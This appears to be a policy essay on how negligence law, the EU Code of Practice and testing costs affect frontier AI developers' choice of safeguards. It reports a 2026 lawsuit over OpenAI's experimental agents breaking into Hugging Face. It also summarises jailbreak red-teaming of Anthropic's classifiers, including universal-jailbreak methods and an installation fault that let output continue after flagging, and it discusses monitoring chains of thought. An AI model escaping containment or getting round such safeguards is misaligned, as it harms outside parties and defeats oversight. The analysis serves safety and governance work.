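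Besides liability, a failure costs the developer lost business and repairs. The new safeguard avoids one failure in every hundred uses, so if those other costs exceed 60 per failure, it is cheaper even where courts defer fully to custom. Costs that high seem plausible after the incidents of 2026.

In the illustration, everyone knows the failure rates, which helps the innovator. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 2,300 trials of each safeguard. A developer can run that many simulated attacks, but nobody has that many real disasters to learn from, and a jury may doubt that the simulations resemble real disasters. Even where courts ignore custom, an innovator with weak evidence could lose.

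### What counts as custom in frontier AI

Legal writers mostly expect courts to apply these rules to AI developers without new legislation. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that frontier developers already face considerable liability if they negligently develop, store or release their models, and that courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Violating a safety statute can be even stronger evidence, and is sometimes conclusive. It is an open question whether a court would treat a breach of SB 53 that way.

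The United States has no single federal standard for what a reasonable AI developer does. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, expects courts to build a standard from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and hindsight about what precautions were possible. A shared framework would be an obvious piece of evidence, but it would not automatically settle a case, particularly while frontier safeguards have a short history and change with each new model.

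How narrowly a court defines the custom also matters. METR's counts would help a lawyer show that having some safeguard on deployment is customary, but not that a particular kind of filter is. A developer that relied on reduced training data could reasonably argue that it was following the custom by different means. That argument would be harder to make if the planned Standards Authority issued a detailed technical standard that named the filter.

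A developer's own research can also become evidence against it. *Operational Agency* (2026) extends the tugboat reasoning to AI, arguing that the availability of safety logs and risk assessments creates a duty to act on them, just as the availability of radios created a duty to listen for weather warnings. It proposes holding developers to the standard of a prudent expert. If a developer tests a new safeguard, finds it better than the filter and shelves it, a victim's lawyers could use the test results after an accident. This might push the developer to deploy the safeguard, or it might teach managers not to commission tests whose results they may not want to act on.

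Legislators could change these incentives directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private oversight scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. The protection could be complete immunity, called a safe harbour, or a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut. If the overseers certified only familiar safeguards, a safe harbour would have the same result as the first row of the table. If they also certified the new safeguard, both developers would pay nothing. Parchomovsky and Stein similarly suggest giving innovations the legal status of custom. Their other reform would end custom's privileged status and have courts compare costs and benefits.

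In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues for relying less on courts and more on regulation in advance, with government bodies or credibly neutral experts able to investigate and reduce the risks.

### The lawsuits of 2026

California's case against OpenAI is the most prominent test so far. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He relies on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares, and on a law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on negligence.

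The introduction to California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* judges OpenAI largely by its own conduct and promises. Bonta alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", misled the public about how securely it tested models and, during experiments, removed protections that it applies to its released products. On this theory, a developer with an unusual safeguard is fairly safe from liability if it describes the safeguard honestly and actually uses it, whatever its rivals do, while one that promises the standard safeguards and neglects them is exposed to liability.

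OpenAI's public reply comes closer to an argument from custom. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He was speaking to a reporter, and OpenAI may not make this argument in court. Even if it did, a court that followed Hand would give the argument limited weight, because a problem common to all the labs may mean that they all need better precautions.

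The suit also weakens Parchomovsky and Stein's assumption that research carries little risk of liability until a product reaches the market, because the Hugging Face attack came from experimental models during testing. A developer trying a new way of containing such models can harm outsiders before it releases anything.

The civil penalties are modest, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants court orders to end the nuisance. Those orders could affect OpenAI's choice of safeguards far more than the penalties. If a judge ordered OpenAI to use a particular method of isolating its agents, OpenAI would need the court's permission to switch to a better one.

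Four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, argue in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have no reliable method of controlling their models. If a court agreed, matching the others' safeguards would not protect any of these developers. The nonprofits' argument resembles Hand's point about a lagging industry, although they too are suing under the unfair competition law.

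Other suits do plead negligence, including Florida's ten-count case against OpenAI and its chief executive, which also alleges gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including minors, rather than harm caused by escaped agents, but it could still produce a ruling on what a reasonable AI developer does.

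Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in a private suit, combines claims of defective design with a claim of negligent undertaking, which can make someone who volunteers to protect others liable for doing it carelessly. Lawyers could try to apply this doctrine to a voluntary safety framework, but they would usually have to show that the developer's carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the promised protection.

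In February, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating SB 53 (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim*, 2026). This complaint, too, was about a broken promise. The accusation and California's suit are better evidence that developers will have to follow what they publish than that courts will punish them for differing from one another. California's and the nonprofits' suits, both filed in November, are too recent to show how judges will respond.

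### Insurers and customers

An insurer that covers a developer's liability takes over the calculation in the table. Where courts defer to custom, it would have to charge the innovator at least 0.6 more than its rival, plus an amount for uncertainty, because a new safeguard has no claims record. The insurer may also ask every applicant the same questions to save work. Cyber insurers, for example, commonly ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication. A form with a box for output filters but none for reduced training data would put an innovator at a disadvantage even if the underwriter had no objection to its method.

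Insurance could also help innovators. A small developer might be able to afford a premium but not one large court judgment, and an insurer with capable engineers could offer a discount for a safeguard that works better. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), by the research group LawAI, argues that insurers have a commercial reason to develop this engineering skill, because AI may shrink established markets such as car insurance while creating new ones.

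Insurers probably have the least influence over safeguards against the worst risks. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's share-offering documents of November 2026, in which the company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. An insurer that will not cover a risk cannot use its policy terms to dictate a developer's safeguards against it. Insurers have more influence over safeguards against ordinary losses, such as an agent deleting a customer's files.

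Large customers have a similar reason for caution. A bank or hospital may have to defend its choice of model in court, and a recognised standard is easier to defend than a safeguard nobody else uses. The smaller labs' fear of a "government-approved" stamp relies on the same reasoning. But few companies sell frontier models, and a customer that wants the strongest one may have little power to dictate its safeguards. A developer can also satisfy a cautious customer by using the new safeguard alongside the familiar one.

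These points about insurers and customers are inferred from how insurance and purchasing generally work, not from the terms set for frontier developers. Application forms, policy exclusions and purchase contracts would be much better evidence of which AI safety standards insurers and buyers demand. They could show whether a developer must use a named safeguard or may demonstrate that another one achieves the same result. It would also help to know whether developers who used an alternative paid more or lost the sale.

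## Which safeguards the common texts require and which they leave open

The wording of a shared framework determines whether an unusual safeguard counts as a departure from it. If the text names an output filter, a developer that relies on reduced training data instead has to justify that choice to regulators, juries and insurers. If the text requires only a low risk of harm, that developer has to prove the same thing as one that uses a filter. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice mixes the two approaches. It leaves developers fairly free to choose safeguards against misuse, lists specific security measures but accepts substitutes, and is strictest about how developers assess risk.

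### Method, outcome and process rules

A method rule specifies the measure a developer must use. An outcome rule sets a required result and lets the developer choose the measure. A process rule requires a developer to plan, test, document and review, but does not specify the measure or the result. These match three of the four types in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, which sorts regulations by whether they require a means or an end, and whether they target one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. The fourth type, a duty to avoid the ultimate harm, works much like liability in court.

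In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum apply this framework to AI. They suggest that a regulator might require a chatbot to answer a request for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline. This is a method rule, so a developer that found a more helpful reply could not use it without breaking the rule. An outcome rule could hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same performance test as any other brake and leave the design to the engineers. Under a process rule, which Coglianese and Crum call management-based regulation, a company identifies its own risks, writes procedures to control them, follows the procedures and corrects what fails. Regulators or outside auditors may inspect the plans.

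In *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), Coglianese and Crum prefer process rules for AI to rules that require particular methods or outcomes. A regulator has to know the right safeguard in advance to write a good method rule, and a wrong guess can do harm. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from learning to discriminate through zip codes, and it may make the problem harder for developers to find. Coglianese and Crum also worry about outcome rules, because a general-purpose model has so many uses that regulators would struggle to monitor the results.

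This second objection is weaker for frontier safety frameworks, which concentrate on a few severe dangers. A tester can count how often a model gives useful help with a known pathogen. But a regulator still has to accept test results as a stand-in for the outcome it cares about, because it cannot count catastrophes that have not happened.

A process rule formally leaves a developer the most freedom. But a reviewer who has no fixed measure or result to check may judge the developer's plan by comparing it with other companies' plans. A skilled reviewer could approve a sound but unfamiliar safeguard that a less confident one would send back with questions.

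Coglianese and Crum would still allow method rules for particular problems where the best practice is obvious. The EU's Code follows roughly this pattern.

### The EU Code, measure by measure

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the safety and security chapter into ten commitments, most of which they break down into more detailed measures. These provisions bear most directly on a developer's choice of safeguards:

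| Provision | What signatories must do | Kind of rule | Room for an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures 1.1 to 1.3 | Write, follow and update a safety framework | Process | Wide, because the developer chooses the safeguards for each level of risk |
| Measure 4.1 | Set criteria for acceptable risk and justify them | Process, with a method rule for four named risks | The developer sets the levels but must use capability tiers for the four risks |
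| Measure 5.1 | Use "appropriate" and robust safety mitigations | Outcome | Wide, because the eight listed kinds are only examples |
| Measure 6.2 | Use the listed security mitigations or equivalents | Method, with substitutes allowed | Depends on how the chapter words each objective |
| Measure 8.1 | Assign responsibility for risk within the company | Process | Other structures are possible, but the listed one brings a presumption of compliance |

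Measure 5.1 covers the safeguards that keep a model from causing harm. They must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and they must take account of how the developer releases the model. The eight examples are:

1. filtering and cleaning training data
2. monitoring and filtering the model's inputs or outputs
3. changing the model's behaviour, for instance by training it to refuse some requests
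4. staging access, such as by starting with vetted users
5. offering tools that help others reduce the risk
6. techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
7. techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as ways to identify each model
8. "other emerging safety mitigations"

Measure 5.1 therefore lists both reduced training data and output filters but requires neither. A developer can switch off its filter, rely on reduced data and still comply, provided it shows that the protection withstands attack. With an open model, for example, an attacker might restore the missing knowledge through fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

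Measure 5.1 requires an "acceptable" level of risk, and the developer writes the criteria for what is acceptable under Measure 4.1. This makes Measure 5.1 unusually loose for a rule that specifies an outcome. A developer can choose almost any safeguard, but it can't be certain that the AI Office will accept its criteria or its evidence.

Measure 4.1 gives developers less freedom in how they judge the risk. For weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. A developer that thinks a model's inclinations matter more than its abilities in judging loss of control may add a measure of inclination to the tiers, but may not replace the tiers with it.

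The reporting duties apply equally to familiar and unfamiliar safety mitigations. Before selling a model in the EU, signatories prepare a report that describes every safety mitigation, how it satisfies Measure 5.1 and where it falls short. They must also be ready to justify choosing any process or measure they rely on to comply, whether common or newer. A developer that copies its rivals' filter must therefore explain it too, although this will usually be easier because others have already justified it.

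### Substitutes for the listed security measures

The chapter is more specific about security, especially protecting model weights from theft. Its fourth appendix lists 25 objectives, each with one or more measures. Some measures are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates. Others are particular to AI developers, such as running models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy their own weights elsewhere.

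Measure 6.2 contains an equivalence clause, which lets a signatory replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. It gives the signatory's organisation and digital infrastructure as examples of reasons for doing so. The signatory does not need approval in advance, but it must justify the substitution in its model report, which normally reaches the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can object later, so the signatory risks having to undo the change.

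The clause gives developers more freedom for some objectives than for others. The chapter's listed measure for preventing unauthorised access to stored weights includes encryption with keys on a particular kind of security chip. A developer could plausibly keep the keys in a different secure device and make a short case that it protects them equally well. The chapter also lists prizes for outsiders who find flaws, as a way to validate the integrity of network software. Mathematical proof that the software has certain properties might serve that purpose better. But where internal expertise is inadequate, the objective is "independent external validation", and the listed measure is an independent external review. Almost no other method could meet that objective, so the right to substitute gives developers little freedom there.

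Security measures are also easier to specify than safeguards on a model's behaviour. Engineers have long experience with encryption and access controls, and people trying to steal model weights will use many of the same methods as people stealing other files. A list of security measures is therefore less likely to commit developers to a poor choice, though it could still become outdated as models get better at breaking into systems.

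Besides permitting substitutes, the chapter acknowledges their value in Recital (f), one of the introductory principles that guide its interpretation. Signatories recognise that developers who can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" with greater efficiency advance the state of the art, and that their innovations merit consideration for wider adoption. The recital also encourages precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risk without needlessly making a model less useful in medicine.

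This helps a developer that wants to argue for an unfamiliar safeguard, but it sets no procedure for obtaining recognition and no deadline for an answer. It also states what the signatories recognise, but the AI Office's recognition matters most. The developer still has to produce the demonstration, which may be the most expensive part.

### What "state of the art" demands

The chapter repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which works against this openness. The requirement could force developers to improve, or push them towards whatever the leading companies already do.

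The glossary defines three levels. A best practice is what developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". More innovative methods rank above the state of the art. A measure is appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for its purpose, and it can come from any of the three levels.

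Under these definitions, a developer required to meet the state of the art has to look beyond what its competitors accept, including at research that no company has yet used. Copying the rest of the industry is not enough, whereas in negligence cases following common practice usually helps the defendant. The words "at least" also leave a developer free to go further.

Most of these requirements concern how developers study risk. They apply to the safety framework as a whole, model evaluations, analysis of how a harm might occur, estimates of its probability and severity, and techniques for testing whether safeguards work. Measures 5.1 and 6.2 require only appropriate mitigations.

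Recital (a) partly closes this gap by stating that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This is very hard to show for a safeguard on a dangerous model, since testers can rarely rule out every way around it. The exception will mostly help developers whose models plainly lack the dangerous ability and who therefore have less need of a safeguard.

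The two recitals could also lead to different conclusions about the same safeguard. In a hypothetical case, a simple technique for reducing training data blocks as many attacks as the most advanced output filter, at half the running cost. An official who sees the technique as less advanced might apply recital (a) and ask the developer to rule out the risk conclusively. Under recital (f), equal results at lower cost would themselves advance the state of the art. The second reading fits the glossary better, because the glossary doesn't require the forefront to be complicated. It also fits the instruction to interpret the chapter in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. But a cautious company might keep the filter until the AI Office confirmed that reading.

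The demand probably affects leaders and followers differently. A leading developer can cite its own research as the forefront, so the phrase may require little new from it. A smaller developer has to show that its method is also at the forefront, most easily by using one that a leader has published. That would raise the standard among careless companies, but it would also draw them towards the leaders' methods. This second effect should be stronger for evaluations than for safeguards, because the wording on evaluations is stricter.

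How officials describe the chapter could add to the pull. The European Commission says the chapter outlines "concrete state-of-the-art practices". If the AI Office took this literally, it could judge what counts as state of the art by the examples the drafters chose in 2025, even though the glossary's definition changes as research advances. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has called the chapter "a minimum standard of practice" that may indicate future global norms. A developer can exceed a minimum without difficulty by doing more of what the chapter describes, but if it does something different, it has to show that its method meets the minimum at all.

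### How company frameworks and other common texts compare

Company frameworks can be even looser. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm specifies an outcome but no numerical threshold, and OpenAI decides whether it has kept the promise. xAI and Magic use benchmark scores, which are easier for outsiders to check but tie a company to a particular test. Measure 5.1 resembles OpenAI's approach, except that a signatory must also explain its judgment to a regulator.

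The White House accord and California's SB 53 consist mainly of process rules. The Paris Call's shutdown mechanism is closer to a method rule, though developers can still choose how to build it. None of these texts would stop a developer from replacing an output filter with reduced training data.

### Human-readable reasoning

Demis Hassabis wants assessments to ensure that models' reasoning is human-readable, which shows how naming a technique could exclude other designs. Many frontier models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or another AI model can read these steps for signs of harmful plans.

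Making readable reasoning a condition of release would rule out a model that reasons in internal numbers without turning them into words, no matter how well its developer could detect harmful plans in those numbers. A model could still pass if its written reasoning were fluent but misrepresented how it reached its answer. The EU chapter mentions filtering out training data that might produce such reasoning, which it calls "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces".

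There is still a good case for naming the technique. Readable reasoning is a safeguard that developers already have and could easily lose. One company might adopt a less readable design because it was faster or cheaper, and others might follow to keep up. An outcome rule would prevent this only if testers could tell whether the replacement safeguard detected as many harmful plans. Until they can, a method rule may preserve readable reasoning where an outcome rule would not.

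That argument supports requiring readable text but letting developers use another monitoring tool if it works better. Researchers could train test models to pursue hidden harmful goals and compare how many each kind of monitoring detects. If reading the text caught 70 of 100 models and the new tool caught 90, a fixed requirement for readable text would be hard to defend. Even then, the developer would need to check that the new tool did not miss dangerous cases that the text would have revealed.

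The EU chapter does not require readable reasoning. It lists transparency into chains of thought as an example of an emerging mitigation. Signatories must give some outside evaluators access to these chains "if available", which allows for models that have none. The chapter also lists a less readable chain of thought as an example of what a developer may need to include in its model report. A developer may therefore abandon readable reasoning, but it should expect to tell the AI Office and answer questions about what replaces it.

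### The dispute over prescriptiveness

Companies have objected to the Code on several grounds, only some of which concern alternative safeguards. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that it created "legal uncertainties" and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Meta had also criticised the Commission's work on these models as stifling innovation. But Kaplan's two stated objections are about legal risk and the reach of the law, and a company could hold both even if the Code blocked none of the safeguards it wanted to use.

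The trade association CCIA Europe criticised the Code more directly as too prescriptive. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), its policy manager Boniface de Champris accepted that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures but called them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate", giving external evaluations as an example. He also said that signatories were still at a disadvantage to non-signatories. If so, companies would have a reason not to sign, which would count against the idea that the Code is effectively mandatory, although most of the large American developers did sign.

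The clearest argument about experimentation came earlier, in an unsigned industry paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Under that draft, developers were expected to commit a specific percentage of engineering hours to risk assessment. The paper warned that this could lock in current approaches and fail to reward new techniques and automation, for example in red teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The objection was sound, because a developer that automated half of its red teaming might test more thoroughly in fewer hours and so miss the quota.

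The same paper asked for security measures focused on outcomes and for the Code to defer to technical standards where feasible. Those requests can conflict, since a technical standard may prescribe many specific methods. In May 2025, a joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025) still called for a "significantly simpler, less prescriptive" text and criticized the compulsory use of third parties in risk assessment.

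The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) states that measures should be hard to circumvent and specific enough for developers to know how to meet them. The drafters also wanted to avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, and they dropped the draft's key performance indicators. The final chapter calls for "adequate" staffing and engineering budgets without setting a percentage of hours. Where less burdensome approaches were at least as safe, the March principles said that "we should support their wider adoption", while recital (f) of the final text says only that such approaches merit consideration.

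These explanations came before Meta's refusal, but they address a conflict behind the industry's complaints. Developers wanted to know exactly what would satisfy the regulator, but they also wanted freedom to do something else. A word like "appropriate" allows that freedom but creates the uncertainty Kaplan complained about, while a detailed list gives developers certainty but less freedom. Measure 6.2 is a reasonable compromise because a company can follow the list if it wants certainty or defend a substitute if it has a better idea.

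The criticism that the chapter is prescriptive therefore has some force against its rules on external evaluation and its compulsory capability tiers, but little against Measure 5.1. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described the text as strongly focused on outcomes. That description fits Measure 5.1 but not the whole chapter.

The chairs who drafted the chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wanted emergency updates to be possible in rare cases, and they wanted the AI Office to keep providing guidance on how to comply as the technology changed. The AI Office could use this guidance to confirm quickly that a new safeguard was acceptable. It could also narrow developers' choices without giving them a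 new version of the Code to accept or refuse, because signatories have already agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act.

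## How evaluation rules and costs affect the choice of safeguards

A developer that signs the EU's Code may replace its output filter if it can show the substitute is good enough. Producing that evidence takes skilled attackers, weeks of work and a lot of computing power. If the evidence costs more than the new safeguard is worth to the developer, it will keep the old one, even though no rule forbids the change.

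### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of testing one safeguard, a filter for its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter made of classifiers, AI models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. They were trained on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the main model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

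The team first defined the threat as a novice trying to make a weapon, who would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. In the test, an attack that extracted one or two dangerous answers did not count as a universal jailbreak, even though that might be all an expert who lacked only one step needed.

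Next, to find out what the model would do without the safeguard, the team used a version of Claude trained to be helpful and never taught to refuse. An AI grader compared the attackers' results with that version's answers. An attack succeeded on a question if it drew out at least half as much relevant detail as that version gave. The EU's Code similarly requires a signatory's model report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model with its abilities fully drawn out.

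Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding software flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. The team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), and paid out $95,000.

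None of the attackers' 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail the unprotected model gave. When the graders required the same detail as that model, the most successful attacker got answers to six questions across all attempts. The team also tested a sample of the attackers' prompts against different protections. About 14% worked against a model with only its ordinary refusal training, and 0.5% worked when both classifiers were running.

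One report seemed to show a complete break of the safeguard. The cause was a fault in how Anthropic had installed it. The model could keep writing for up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version, trained to block information about chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of automated attacks in a test set, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but the human attackers had not targeted the improved version. The 2025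 study therefore had not yet shown that a single system could both withstand such attacks and be tolerable to customers.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested usable systems against human attackers. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The old design did worse than the 2025 results had suggested. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in it, four of which let them get answers to all eight questions.

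The team tried three replacements. The first was a classifier that read each answer together with its request, which caught more attacks but used 50% more compute. The second screened everything with a small model and passed suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The third replaced the small model in the first stage with a check on the guarded model's internal activity, which takes very little compute.

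| System | Attempts by attackers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of compute, using about a fortieth as much as the single classifier and less than a twentieth as much as the old design. The fall in refusals is more modest, from 0.073% with the old design to 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' own tests. They instead compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, which makes the fall look larger.

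The improvement in robustness is the least certain result. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the old design's rate, they would have found three or four in the same number of attempts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. If the two measured rates are the true ones, confirming the difference by the usual statistical standards would take roughly a million attempts against each system, or nearly 9,000 hours per system at these attackers' pace.

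The skill of the attackers also affects the result. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer in as much detail as an unprotected model. Expert attackers outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic also had various versions attacked by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and FAR.AI.

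### Why a different kind of safeguard is harder to test

Anthropic was replacing one filter with another, so it could reuse most of its test. A developer can see how a model behaves without a filter by switching the filter off. If it wanted to rely on reduced training data instead, it would have to train a second model on the full data for comparison, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. It could compare smaller models, but would then have to show that the result holds at full size.

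The measurements would also need to change. A model that never learned about a pathogen may answer a medical researcher's question poorly instead of refusing it, and a test that counts refusals would record no harm to the user. Filters add a cost to every conversation, while most of the cost of removing data comes before the model is finished. A test designed around filters could therefore make removing data look better for users than it is and, depending on when the developer counts the money, more expensive than it is.

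In *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research by a large international group, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call removing dangerous material from training data promising, especially against complex harms such as help with weapons. Some evidence suggests that it protects open models more robustly than other techniques, which users can undo by training a model on fewer than 100 examples. But developers struggle to find every dangerous passage in an enormous dataset. Bengio and colleagues also stress that there is little evidence about how well any safeguards work in the real world, partly because models and attacks change quickly. A developer that kept its filter would therefore also be relying on incomplete evidence.

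### What the EU Code expects of an evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their case for releasing the model depends on it. They must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether people have got round it and how likely it is to become less effective. If a developer adds reduced training data as a safeguard while keeping its filter, it can test the new measure fairly lightly. If it removes the filter, it must test the new measure much more thoroughly, because the argument that the model is safe now depends on that measure.

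The chapter also requires qualified staff, adequate computing power and enough time to design, run and analyse the tests. It suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. This isn't a compulsory waiting period, and a developer can often do the work while it is still finishing the model. The time allowed must also reflect how new the evaluation method is, so a safeguard that needs a new kind of test may need longer than a filter that testers already know how to attack.

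Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators and give them the same sort of access, information and time. One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model. The other applies when a developer has searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has not found one. The developer can then proceed without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore does not rule out an unusual safeguard, but it weakens the case for one that already has little evidence behind it.

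Changing a safeguard after release can be harder. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the reasons its developer gave for calling the risk acceptable, the developer must complete a new risk assessment before putting the changed version on the market. Removing a filter that those reasons relied on would probably require a new assessment, even if the filter is separate software and the model itself is unchanged, because the chapter says that assessments should take surrounding software into account.

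A developer need not repeat earlier work that is still valid. If it swaps one filter for another, its tests of what the underlying model can do should mostly still apply, but changing the training data produces a new model, so the developer must redo much of that testing. The rule is sensible because the new model may differ in ways nobody intended, but it makes changes to training harder to justify than changes to the software around a model.

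### Models "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one

Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that resembles one already known to be acceptable, which the chapter calls a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full assessment, with its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well. A developer can assume this about its own models but would rarely have enough information about a rival's, so a company releasing its first frontier model will usually have nothing to compare it with.

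The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference, including a difference in safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

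A model that qualifies does not need external evaluation for that risk. Its developer also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can skip the report updates required every six months for its most capable models.

A developer can change a safeguard without automatically losing this exemption. Suppose it releases a smaller version of an approved model, using reduced training data and keeping the filter. The exemption probably survives, because neither change should raise the risk. If the developer also drops the filter, the model may still meet the benchmark condition easily, since a model that never learned the dangerous material should score lower. The last condition is harder to meet, because the developer must judge whether losing the filter could foreseeably raise the risk and leave a wide enough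 margin for uncertainty. It could keep the exemption if it had strong evidence that the reduced data limits the risk, but otherwise it would have to pay for an external evaluation.

This gives developers a reason to avoid changing safeguards in minor releases. A flaw discovered later could also require more work on several models. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference for each model that depended on it, or to do the work it had skipped.

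The exemption matters much less for a company's most powerful new model. Developers release such models largely because they can do more than earlier ones, so the models' scores will usually exceed those of any reference. The models then need external evaluation whatever safeguards they use. The extra cost of a new safeguard is only the difference between testing it and retesting the old one, so the launch of a new flagship is often the cheapest time to change safeguards.

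### Costs and the supply of evaluators

Developers rarely publish the cost of a complete evaluation, but the Anthropic studies allow a rough estimate. The 2025 programme paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour. This greatly understates the real cost, because most attackers earned little or nothing and the figure excludes computing and Anthropic's own staff. Comparing the 2026 system reliably with its predecessor would take 9,000 hours of testing on each system. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour for specialists, that would cost about $1.3 million per system.

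Outside evaluators have often had less time than the Code suggests. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, half the time the Code suggests, under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. Later the same month, METR (2026) again had ten business days, this time to try Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks. Both reviews assessed whether the models could greatly speed up AI research. Because they did not test safeguards, and METR may have prepared or analysed its tests outside the access period, they do not prove that anyone broke the Code. However, they suggest that evaluators would have little time to test an unfamiliar safeguard.

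Access improved in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

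Evaluators also have to be independent. Anthropic says they should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money. This is a good rule, but it excludes some of the people who know the models best and does not settle who will pay the others. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding outside evaluation while questions remained about the field's science and independence.

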